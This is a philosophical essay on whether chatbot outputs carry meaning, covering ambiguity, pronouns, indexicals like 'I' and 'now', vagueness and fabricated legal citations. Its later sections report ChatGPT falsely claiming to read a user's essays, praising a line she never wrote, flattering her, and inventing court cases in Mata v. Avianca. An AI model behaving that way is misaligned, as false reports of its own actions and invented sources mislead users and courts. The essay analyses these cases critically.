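*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a collection of 5,712 Chinese sentences covering 18 types of structural ambiguity. The paper tests models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families and finds that they were more uncertain about what to generate when a sentence was ambiguous.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tested one model each from Anthropic (Claude 4.5 Sonnet), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro), OpenAI (GPT-5.1) and DeepSeek on business tasks. The researchers planted three ambiguities in each task. They gave the models a good deal of help by describing the possible types in the prompt and telling them to report exactly three. All four models had F1 scores consistently above 0.93 on two types, inconsistent information and imprecise definitions.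 F1 takes account of both missed ambiguities and false alarms. Results on the other types varied much more. Most of the planted ambiguities were not words with two meanings, like "bat".

Even a perfect score would not show what a model's own words mean. If ants left a trail in the shape of "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", a linguist could list both readings, but listing them would not give the trail either meaning. A speaker can also use a word in one sense without noticing that it is ambiguous. Sita was thinking of an animal and may never have considered that "bat" had another meaning.

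If a chatbot's sentence mentions a bat, a user can ask which kind it meant. The reply is a new output, which the model may base on the same clues in the conversation that any reader could use. It is more informative to ask the question many times from the same point in the conversation, as one could do with "Marion Starlight". If half the answers are "the animal" and half are "the sports kind", it is doubtful that anything had settled the reading before the user asked.

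## Pronouns, "I" and "tall": context-dependence without intentions

A sentence can leave its content open even if none of its words is ambiguous. Stone and Stojnić point out that "She is happy" might be about a cat called Betty, a friend called Annie or Annie's daughter. "She" has the same meaning each time, roughly that its referent is a single female, but that meaning doesn't determine which of them the sentence is about. In "That goes back there", "back" indicates that the object was in that place before, but the words leave open which object and which place.

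King (2024), in *Précis of felicitous underspecification*, calls such expressions supplementives, because something in the context has to supplement their meanings. His list includes adjectives like "tall", words such as "ready" and "only", possessives, and tense. If the people under discussion are Rebecca, Fall and Dan, "Only Rebecca swam" is true when Rebecca swam and the other two didn't, whatever anybody else did. Because tense is on the list, nearly every English sentence contains a supplementive. For example, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would have been false in 1603, when the royal court was in Valladolid. If only intentions can supplement these meanings, a chatbot without intentions could output unambiguous English words and still express hardly any definite content.

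### Whose red glasses

On the standard view, the speaker's intention supplies what the words leave open. Kaplan held in 1989 that pointing merely makes this intention visible. King argued in 2013 that the speaker must also coordinate with the audience. *A Defence of Intentionalism about Demonstratives* defends the stronger view that the intention alone determines the referent. On this view, if a man at a dog park points and says "This is Fido", his gesture may help a listener find the dog, but it doesn't help make "this" refer to it.

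The case of the doctor with the stopped watch is a problem for the strong version, because his "she" seemed to refer to Jane although he had Mary in mind. A defender can reply that he had two conflicting intentions, to refer to Mary and to refer to the patient in that room, and that the second determines the reference.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply the standard view to chatbots. In "Sita told David a joke. He laughed uncontrollably", "he" probably refers to David, but the speaker might be pointing at another man. A chatbot cannot point, but they argue that its pronouns need not always refer back to something in the text, because people can use "he" for a conspicuous man without pointing at him. They add that even a pronoun that does refer back can have several possible referents.

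Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will probably think Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if Sita can only make people out at a distance with her red glasses on, it is natural to think Sita was wearing them. Either woman might also have been wearing the other's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a chatbot output these sentences, there would be no fact about what it had literally said, and the output would be meaningless.

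### Rules of discourse

Stojnić, Stone and the philosopher Ernie Lepore deny that a speaker's intentions determine what a pronoun refers to, even when the speaker is a person. In *Discourse and logical form* (2017), they argue that conventions determine what "he" refers to, just as a convention makes "I" refer to the speaker. They represent the context as a list of candidate referents, ranked by prominence. Each new word can change the ranking, and a pronoun refers to the highest-ranked candidate of the right gender and number. Grammatical position, stress and pointing affect the ranking. Stone and Stojnić add that these effects vary from one language to another, as one would expect of conventions.

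The way sentences connect also affects the ranking. "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there" is coherent because the second sentence explains the first. If the second sentence were "He likes spinach", a reader would look for an explanation and not find one. Linguists call such connections coherence relations. Stojnić, Stone and Lepore used them in a 2013 paper to explain how utterances relate to the situations they describe.

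"Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. If Liz acted because of what Phil did, the relation between the clauses is Result, and "him" refers to Phil. If the sentence compares two things done to Stanley, the relation is Parallel, and "him" refers to Stanley. According to Stone and Stojnić, a pronoun under Parallel takes its referent from the same grammatical position in the previous clause. "Him" is the object of "poked", so it refers to Stanley, the object of "tickled".

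An intentionalist can explain these readings too. A speaker who wants to compare what Phil and Liz did to Stanley needs her listeners to take "him" to mean Stanley, so she must intend that reading. Stone and Stojnić answer with a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Kehler reports that people find it odd, as if the speaker had mistakenly called Reagan "her".

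If listeners were working out the speaker's intention, they would have good reason to choose Thatcher. She is the only woman in the sentence, English pronouns generally refer to the subject of the previous clause, and the result would make sense. Yet Stone and Stojnić think this reading is hard to get even after the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. They conclude that listeners follow a rule, which applies even when it produces nonsense. Stressing "her" lets it refer to Thatcher, but then the sentence no longer makes the same comparison.

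Kehler's sentence is good evidence that English limits what a speaker can do with a pronoun, but weaker evidence that the speaker's intention plays no role within those limits. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could treat "her" like "boot" in Toronto, as another case where convention limits what a speaker can intend. The limit may also come from something other than convention. Pagin, in *Linguistic Conventions or Open-Ended Reasoning*, argues that convention plays a smaller role in prominence and coherence than Stojnić claims, and that a larger role belongs to constraint satisfaction, in which, roughly, a listener looks for the interpretation that best meets several demands at once. To explain Kehler's sentence, however, the demand to match one grammatical object with another would have to outweigh nearly all the others.

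### What fixes the connection

The rule for "him" applies only once something has settled whether the relation is Result or Parallel. *Discourse and method* objects that the theory "merely suppresses" its appeals to the context outside language instead of eliminating them. Two people could use the same words about Phil, Stanley and Liz, one to tell a story of revenge and the other to list Stanley's misfortunes. A natural explanation is that they intended different things.

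Stone and Stojnić answer that the sentence is ambiguous. It has two logical forms, one containing Result and the other Parallel, and each determines by itself what "him" refers to. This lets them keep the claim in *Discourse and logical form* that cues outside language play no part in determining a pronoun's referent. But their theory turns a problem about context into one about ambiguity, because something still has to select the logical form, just as something had to select one of the two words spelled "racket". A chatbot's sentence must then get its logical form from the process that produced it or from the surrounding text.

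This still helps somewhat, because text often makes a connection explicit. If a chatbot outputs "Phil tickled Stanley, so Liz poked him", the word "so" marks the relation as Result. Stone and Stojnić find several kinds of coherence in ChatGPT's replies to Amanda Guinzburg. In one reply, ChatGPT explained that it had not mentioned Madonna or Instagram "because I never saw them". Stone and Stojnić add that replacing "them" with "specific references like Madonna or Instagram" would make the output longer without improving it.

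A user's question can also settle how the two sentences are connected. Suppose the user asks how Sita, whose eyesight is so bad, managed to recognise Maya, and the chatbot outputs the two sentences about the red glasses. The second sentence answers the question only if "she" refers to Sita. If the user asks instead what Maya looked like that day, "she" refers to Maya.

"Her" is harder to explain with these rules. If "she" raises its own referent to the top of the ranking, "her" should refer to the same woman, who would then be wearing her own glasses. But if Sita's red glasses had vanished from her desk the week before, a reader might conclude that Maya was wearing Sita's. Anyone defending the rules would have to explain how the disappearance keeps Sita prominent for "her" but not for "she". *Demonstratives, context-sensitivity, and coherence* (2024) argues more generally that Stojnić's theories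 of pointing and demonstratives are seriously incomplete.

Written outputs also lack stress, which is supposed to help distinguish the logical forms. Readers of novels manage without it. But if nothing in a chatbot's text favours either Result or Parallel, a program that reads the text aloud may have to choose between them by stressing "him" or leaving it unstressed.

### The answering machine

"I", "here" and "now" seem to depend less on speakers' intentions. Sidelle notes in *The Answering Machine Paradox* (1991) that almost everyone who has analysed these words agrees that they refer to the person who makes the utterance, its place and its time. It seems to follow that "I am here now" is true whenever anybody says it. Yet people have recorded "I am not here now" on their answering machines, and callers have taken the message to be true.

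Sidelle proposed that the owner of an answering machine uses it to speak at a distance. She makes the utterance when somebody calls, so "now" refers to the time of the call. Critics object that this leads to paradoxes like the one G. E. Moore found in "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining." Briciu defends the proposal against these critics in *Indexicals and Communicative Affordances*. *Indexicals and utterance production* (2010) instead distinguishes the agent, the production of the sentence and the mechanism the agent chose for conveying it. *Shifty characters* (2014) argues that recording devices have brought new conventions for "I", "here" and "now".

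Radulescu (2025), in *On Detonating*, objects to explaining "now" by the time of a speech act. If he leaves a note on his office door that reads "I'm not in right now", "now" refers to the time when a student reads it. But it is unclear when he *said* that he was out. It might have been when he wrote the note, each time somebody read it, or the whole time it was on the door. Other actions raise the same question. If he sets a timer on his kettle and the water boils sixteen hours later, it is hard to say when he boiled it.

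Radulescu proposes that each use of "now" has a detonation condition and refers to the time when that condition is met. For the note on the door, the condition is that somebody reads it, while for a postcard that says "the Sun is now finally out", it is that somebody writes it. He believes the speaker's intention selects the condition from a list that speakers of the language know, though he doesn't argue for this part of his view.

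A chatbot may have no intention that could select a condition, but a convention for chat messages could. A user who reopens yesterday's conversation and finds "It is now 2:10 in the afternoon" will take "now" to refer to when the message was sent, not to when she rereads it. People already date messages this way, and the practice applies as easily to messages from a program.

It also prevents anyone from defending an outdated answer by changing the time it refers to. Suppose a model's training text ends in March, when a bridge was closed for repairs, and the bridge reopened in June. If a user asks about the bridge in October and the chatbot outputs "The bridge is now closed", the output is false, because the user asked in October and nothing about how people use chat messages supports taking "now" to refer to March.

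Baggio and Murphy ask where a language model is, if "here" is supposed to refer to its location. The model may be running in a data centre in Oregon, but if a tourist tells a chatbot that she is in Lisbon and asks about the water, its reply "The tap water here is safe to drink" is about Lisbon. The conversation supplies the place, wherever the computers are. If she has not mentioned a place and the chatbot has no other information about where she is, their doubt is justified.

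### Who "I" is

"I" causes more trouble because the usual rule requires a speaker, and a chatbot has several candidates for that role. Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot with the persona of Nora, a guide who grew up in Porto. "I" might refer to the model (the trained network that serves all the customers), the running instance (the process that handles one conversation), Nora, or the company. The table assumes that the company sold the user her ticket at a station counter and that no person or program has opened the essay she mentioned.

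| Output | Model | Running instance | Persona | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I finished training last year" | True | False | False | False |
| "I started running ten minutes ago" | False | True | False | False |
| "I grew up in Porto" | False | False | True in the fiction | False |
| "I sold you this ticket" | False | False | False | True |
| "I have read your essay" | False | False | False | False |
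| "I have never met your sister" | True | True | True | True |

ChatGPT's claim to be reading every word of Guinzburg's essays is like the claim about the essay in the table. The model was not reading them, and neither was the instance or anyone at OpenAI. A persona could have read them in a story, but Guinzburg was not asking for one. A critic can therefore call the output false without deciding what "I" refers to.

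Baggio and Murphy doubt that "I" has a suitable referent, because neither a model nor a persona occupies the right sort of space. If a speaker must also have intentions, a chatbot without them is not a speaker, so "I" has no referent under the usual rule that it refers to the speaker. The prominence theory does not avoid this problem. Its example of a word that refers by rule is "I", but the rule depends on who is speaking, which the words alone don't determine.

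One possible convention for chatbots is that "I" refers to whatever the user's "you" refers to. When Guinzburg asked, "are you actually reading these?", she had intentions, so even an intentionalist can accept that her "you" referred to something. The output's "I" could then get its referent from her question. But like most users, she probably didn't distinguish the model from the running instance. Her "you" may not have referred to one rather than the other, in which case the "I" in the reply wouldn't either.

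### Truth on every admissible reading

A sentence can be true without having exactly one reading. A reading is admissible if the words, the grammar and the surrounding text all allow it. Under supervaluationism, a rule philosophers have applied to vague words, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every admissible reading, and otherwise neither. On this rule, "I have never met your sister" is true even if nothing settles which of the four candidates "I" refers to.

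Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate the context-dependence of "tall" with the sentence "Malik is quite tall", which Sita says about a five-year-old boy she babysits. Malik is 130 cm tall. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the average height of boys his age as 102–109 cm, a figure they got from ChatGPT, so Sita seems to have said something true, even though Malik is short compared with human beings in general. They hold that the speaker's intention generally determines the comparison class.

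To see how much depends on the comparison class, suppose a person is quite tall for a class if his height *h* exceeds the class's average *m* by at least *d* centimetres, so that *h* − *m* ≥ *d*. "Quite tall" is vague, so let *d* be anything from 5 to 20. The averages for the school and for people in general are only illustrations.

| Comparison class | Average height *m* | 130 − *m* | "Malik is quite tall" |
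|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old boys | 102–109 cm | 21 to 28 | True for every *d* |
| Pupils at his primary school | 120 cm | 10 | True only if *d* is 10 or less |
| People in general | 160 cm | −30 | False for every *d* |

Suppose a user writes that Malik has just turned five and asks whether he is tall for his age, and the chatbot outputs "Malik is quite tall". Only the first class is then admissible. That class is still inexact, because it could contain boys from one country or from the whole world, and *d* is inexact too. But even on the least favourable combination, an average of 109 and a *d* of 20, Malik exceeds the required height by a centimetre. The output is therefore true on every admissible reading, though nothing has selected a unique proposition.

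If the chatbot outputs the same sentence without any information about Malik's age or the purpose of the comparison, all three classes may be admissible, in which case the sentence is neither true nor false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call such an output indeterminate only if it is not "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. This exception is large, because chatbots produce nearly all their output in response to prompts.

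The rule also applies to Sita and Maya. Suppose that nothing in a conversation favours any of the four readings on which "she" and "her" each refer to Sita or Maya. If neither woman was wearing red glasses, the second sentence is false on all four. If Maya was wearing her own and Sita wasn't wearing any, it is true on one reading and false on three, so it is neither true nor false. A user can't tell from the output who was wearing the glasses, but the output does contain some information, because all four readings imply that one of the women was wearing red glasses.

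### No unique proposition

King's work on human speakers is a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye's inference from the lack of a unique proposition to meaninglessness, though King does not oppose appeals to intentions. His 2021 book describes what he calls felicitous underspecification, in which a context-dependent expression has a range of candidate values instead of a unique one, yet there is nothing wrong with using it (3:16 AM, *Jeffrey King and Felicitous Underspecifications*). Buchanan's review, *Felicitous Underspecification* (2024), mentions tense and definite descriptions among the constructions the book covers.

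King describes surfing with a friend, Glenn, when he noticed some people to the south getting incredible rides and said, "Those guys are good." They were part of a loose line of surfers that stretched about a quarter of a mile. He says it is easy to imagine that he had no exact group in mind and that nothing else picked one out. Several overlapping groups were equally good candidates for what "those guys" referred to, but Glenn found the remark perfectly acceptable.

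Suppose the remark could have been about the nearest five, six or seven surfers. If all seven surfed well, it was true on every reading. If only the seventh kept falling off, it was true of the first two groups and arguably false of the third, so it may have been neither true nor false, but it would still be very odd to call it meaningless.

King contrasts this with saying "He is smart" when nobody has mentioned a man, no man is conspicuous, and the speaker has no man in mind. In that case "he" doesn't seem to have a value. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that chatbot outputs are like this case, because King's intention to talk about some surfers to his south at least narrowed the candidates, whereas a chatbot has no such intention.

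This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. Outputs would now be meaningless because nothing limits their readings, not because more than one reading is left. The argument then depends on whether anything besides an intention can limit those readings. The user's question about Malik's age seems to, since it rules out a comparison with people in general whatever the chatbot intends.

Other philosophers dispute King's account. In *Is there such a thing as felicitous underspecification?*, Speaks (2024) asks how an expression without a unique value can contribute to a conversation. King answers with a principle about how remarks containing such expressions change what the participants take for granted. *Metasemantics, context, and felicitous underspecification* (2024) challenges both this principle and the role King gives to intentions.

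A critic who denies that such cases exist would have to identify a unique group that "those guys" refers to. King's intention was too imprecise to determine one, so something else would have to. This would be unwelcome to an intentionalist, because whatever determined the group without an exact intention might also determine a reading for a chatbot's output.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have their general argument that an output isn't tied to English unless its producer has intentions. If readings from every possible language were admissible, no output would be true on all of them, because in some language "tall" means "short". But that problem would apply equally to "Malik is 130 centimetres tall", which needs no comparison class.

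## What content settles about truth, fabricated references and assertion

If a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of France", almost everyone will call the output false. Whether it is strictly false depends on what gives outputs content, if anything does. Stone and Stojnić can accept the verdict because they think the output is an English sentence with its usual meaning. So can philosophers who trace the meaning to the people who wrote the training text. Cappelen and Dever's Whole Hog Thesis also implies that the chatbot has made a false assertion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the string expresses no proposition, so it is neither true nor false. On their view, calling it "false" can only be shorthand for a remark about how readers will interpret it.

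### A conversation about unread essays

In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, Guinzburg (2025) published unedited screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a letter to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it output "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". She then sent a link to an essay on Medium, and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. Stone and Stojnić point out that "stunning" normally expresses a speaker's own judgement, which requires the speaker to know the work.

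Later, Guinzburg was surprised that a reply had not mentioned Madonna or Instagram, and asked whether ChatGPT was actually reading her essays. According to the output, it was reading every word. The output also included praise for a line about Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown", which she had not written. A later output stated that the program had failed to open one essay on Substack but could usually read the full text of pieces on Medium. Stone and Stojnić say this wrongly implied that it had read her Medium essays.

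Stone and Stojnić argue that calling "I am actually reading them" false presupposes that it makes a claim, and that the other complaints presuppose content too. Critics accuse chatbots of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, but nobody can tell whether a text agrees with a user without knowing what the text means. Anyone who calls the line about Instagram a "hallucination", the usual term for invented detail, recognises that a better output could have quoted a real line. Stone and Stojnić conclude that people who find such conversations appalling have good reason to accept that the outputs are meaningful.

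### Whether criticism needs content

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that ersatz meaning, the meaning readers pretend the outputs have, is enough for criticism. They already describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation", which doesn't commit them to saying that the sentences really have that interpretation. Suppose lichen on a rock beside a polluted stream happens to form the words "SAFE TO DRINK". A ranger would scrape it off because walkers might believe it, and she might well call it false without thinking that the lichen means anything. Similarly, a critic can object that ChatGPT's outputs would give Guinzburg false beliefs about what the program was doing, without granting that the outputs made any claim.

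Stone and Stojnić also imagine two other systems that might have produced the same dialogue. In one, hidden human workers write every reply at great speed. The other is a simple program that retrieves passages of text and stitches them together. Users would have the same experience with all three systems, and developers would have the same faults to fix, so Stone and Stojnić think we should judge them all by the same standard of meaning. The example supports a standard that ignores the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the standard has to be content, because readers would also attribute the same meaning to the dialogue in each case.

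Readers' mistakes are harder for the reply to explain. Suppose ChatGPT had output "I am not actually reading them", and Guinzburg had overlooked the "not". Most people would say that she had misread a true sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that anyone can strictly misunderstand an output, but they could say that she broke the rules of the pretence, as a child pretending that cushions are islands can still miscount the islands. This would match the usual verdict only if the rules gave the words on the screen their conventional English meanings, however a particular reader understood them. The outputs that are false under such rules would be nearly the same ones that Stone and Stojnić call false. The two sides would still disagree about whether those outputs are actually false or false only within the pretence.

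The conversation also had problems other than falsehood. Fact-checkers treat "a stunning piece" as an opinion, which they can neither verify nor refute. Stone and Stojnić add that even if a future program could judge essays and found Guinzburg's stunning, extravagant flattery would still be objectionable. ChatGPT also offered to write part of her letter, although she had never asked for help with writing. An offer is neither true nor false, but Stone and Stojnić see this one as typical of designs that keep people using a product.

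### What a test score measures

Suppose researchers give a chatbot 200 factual questions, and a marker compares each answer with a key. One question, from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, is whether any mammals can fly. The chatbot answers that bats can, and the marker gives it a point. The chatbot scores 170 in total, or 85%.

For Stone and Stojnić, the score means that 85% of the answers were true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept the same score, but for them it means that a reader who interpreted the answers in the most natural way would have arrived at a truth 85% of the time. The views agree on the score because the marker decides what each answer means by reading it as English, and she can't tell from the key whether the answer already had that meaning. Neither a higher nor a lower score would therefore be evidence about whether outputs have content. The marker also doesn't need to identify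 a unique proposition, since an answer that is true on every admissible reading should be marked correct.

The two views can disagree about whether a particular mark is correct. Suppose another question asks what is stuck in a window, and the chatbot's hidden reasoning again mistakes a cricket bat for the animal. The marker sees only the answer, "A bat", and gives it a point. If the process that produced the word determines which word it is, the answer was false, and the score should have been 169. If an answer means only what a reader would naturally take it to mean, the marker was right to give the point. Someone who believes outputs have content can therefore say that a competent marker with a perfect key made a mistake she could not have detected from the answer.

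The score doesn't measure honesty under either interpretation. Stone and Stojnić quote developers who want models to be honest, by which the developers mean not fabricating information or misleading the user. But a true sentence can mislead, as the remark about Medium might have done if it was true of the program's usual abilities but left Guinzburg with a false belief about her own essays.

### A case that no court decided

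In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the federal judge Castel examined court papers in which a lawyer had cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a US appeals court. That court's clerk confirmed that the decision was not authentic and that nobody named Varghese had been a party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010. The docket number came from someone else's case against the Attorney General, and the volume and page number came from *J.D. v. Azar*, which a different court had decided.

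On a causal theory, the name in "The Eleventh Circuit decided *Varghese* in 2019" should lead back to a case, but there isn't one. The details of the invented case presumably came from text about many real lawsuits. But if most of those details had come from a single lawsuit, Cappelen and Dever's principle of the dominant causal source might imply that "Varghese" denoted that lawsuit. This would be hard to believe, since the lawyer had not cited a real case under the wrong name. Cappelen and Dever could answer that their principle covers information a system receives about something, whereas ChatGPT made up this name while generating text.

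Not every fabricated citation contains an empty name. The invented opinion in *Varghese* cites "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines", supposedly an Eleventh Circuit decision of 2008. The Supreme Court decided a real case with that name in 1996, but Castel writes that the Eleventh Circuit one "does not exist as cited". A causal theorist can say that the name refers to the Supreme Court case and that the citation gets the court and the year wrong.

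"Varghese" has no such bearer, and philosophers have treated such names in at least three ways. Bertrand Russell analysed apparent references to non-existent things as claims that something fits a description. Alexius Meinong held that an object can have properties without existing, as Pegasus has wings. *Denotation Without Answerability*, by the newsletter writer anotherpanacea, contrasts these two views in discussing another fabricated citation, "Matter of Bourguignon". A third view is that a sentence with an empty name is neither true nor false. The table compares the results, using the version of Meinong's view that treats the cited case as part of a fiction.

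| Sentence | The name stands for a description | A name without a bearer leaves a gap | The name stands for something fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eleventh Circuit decided *Varghese* in 2019" | False | Neither true nor false | True in the fiction, false in fact |
| "There is no such case as *Varghese*" | True | Neither, without a special rule | True |
| "In ChatGPT's text, *Varghese* is about an airline passenger" | True | Neither, without a special rule | True |

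The second option follows naturally if a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition. However, it needs a special rule for "There is no such case as *Varghese*", which is plainly true. It also causes trouble for the argument from criticism, because a fabricated citation is among the worst things a chatbot can output, yet it would lack the truth-evaluable content that such criticism is supposed to presuppose. Stone and Stojnić's remark about hallucination is weaker, since it requires only that more successful outputs *could* refer to real sources.

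The fictional option suits later discussion of the invented opinion. ChatGPT's text first describes a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, and then a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to let board a flight from Bangkok. A reader can report this correctly without believing that either man existed. The option fits the lawyer's original use of ChatGPT less well, because he was looking for real lawsuits, and a novelist only invites readers to imagine one. When Castel puts "Varghese" in quotation marks and calls its legal analysis "gibberish", he seems to be referring to the fake opinion itself, which does exist and is attached to his order.

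Russell's theory seems to handle the original claim best. Kripke's examples show that people can refer to Gödel even if they describe him wrongly, and "Zicherman" works similarly. But even when a case name has no bearer, a legal citation gives an unusually full description, with the parties, court, year, volume and page. No case fits that description, so the claim that the court decided such a case is false. Anotherpanacea also tends to side with Russell, and observes that a fabricated citation is structured enough to guide what people do before anyone discovers the fabrication. A marker need not choose among these theories, because none of them makes the claim true in fact.

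### Sentences that nobody asserts

To assert something is, roughly, to put it forward as true. An assertion needs content, since otherwise there would be nothing to put forward, but a sentence can have content without anyone asserting it. For example, a grammar book might print "The cat has eaten the fish" to illustrate the present perfect. Students can translate the sentence and say what would make it true, but the author isn't claiming that any cat ate a fish, so she hasn't made an error if none did.

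Similarly, an actor in a play looks through a painted window and says "It is snowing". The audience must understand the sentence to follow the story, so it must have its ordinary meaning. But even if it is snowing outside the theatre, the actor hasn't informed anyone about the weather.

The citation of *Varghese* shows the same difference, because it appeared both in ChatGPT's output and in a document filed with a court. Another lawyer signed that document beneath a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that its contents were true, which makes it a clear case of assertion. Anyone who accepts that outputs have content can say that the words already had meaning in ChatGPT's output and that the lawyer then used them to assert something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to say that the words acquired a meaning only when a person used them.

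Similarly, "I am actually reading them" can be false without being a lie, because a liar must also assert something and believe it is false.

### Saying without asserting

Some theories make it harder to separate content from assertion, because they explain the meaning of words through assertion. On David Lewis's theory, a community speaks a particular language because its members follow conventions of truthfulness and trust. They try to assert only what they believe, and they tend to believe what others assert. Keiser (2020), in *Language without information exchange*, objects that people also use language to entertain, manipulate, perform ceremonies and construct formal proofs. Someone who says that North Korean archaeologists have discovered an ancient unicorn lair may want a laugh without wanting anyone to believe her. To get it, she first has to direct her audience's attention to the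 idea of the discovery.

Keiser therefore makes attention the basis of meaning. A speaker means something by an expression if she utters it intending an audience to attend to that thing, at least partly because they recognise her intention. This resembles Grice's account, with attention in place of belief. A population speaks a language if its members have conventions of using its expressions directly in this way. Keiser calls such use locutionary action, which in ordinary terms is saying something, whether or not one asserts it. The grammar book's author says something in this sense when she gets students to think of a cat that has eaten a fish so that they will notice the verb.

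The theory also gives separate meanings to the parts of a sentence. English speakers conventionally use "Elizabeth Warren" to direct attention to Warren, and "was warned" to direct attention to the property of having been warned. Theories based on assertion start from whole sentences, so they allow interpretations that reassign what the words refer to while preserving what the sentences say. Words like "the" and "is" don't direct attention to anything in particular, so Keiser takes their meanings to be whatever they must contribute to give the phrases containing them the right meanings.

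Keiser's theory requires intentions to be conventional in a community, but not to be present in every exchange. Once the conventions exist, people can sometimes rely on the known meanings of words instead. "I am actually reading them" could therefore have its English content because of what English speakers conventionally do with such words, even if ChatGPT intended nothing. This works only if the output belongs to English. Keiser explains what makes a language the language of a community, but that doesn't settle whether a particular string belongs to the language. The ants' trail would not become a sentence merely because people nearby spoke English. A defender of chatbot content also has to explain how the output's production makes it English, perhaps using Stone and Stojnić's account of learned words, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye will insist that the explanation requires an intention.

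If such an addition succeeds, it can apply even to *Varghese*. Keiser suggests in a footnote that an empty name means whatever content, if any, people conventionally use it to convey. There was presumably no convention for "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" before ChatGPT output it, but lawyers conventionally join two names with "v." to direct attention to a lawsuit between the parties. So even before any lawyer put the invented citation in a brief, it could bring such a lawsuit to a reader's mind, and the claim that the Eleventh Circuit had decided one could be false.
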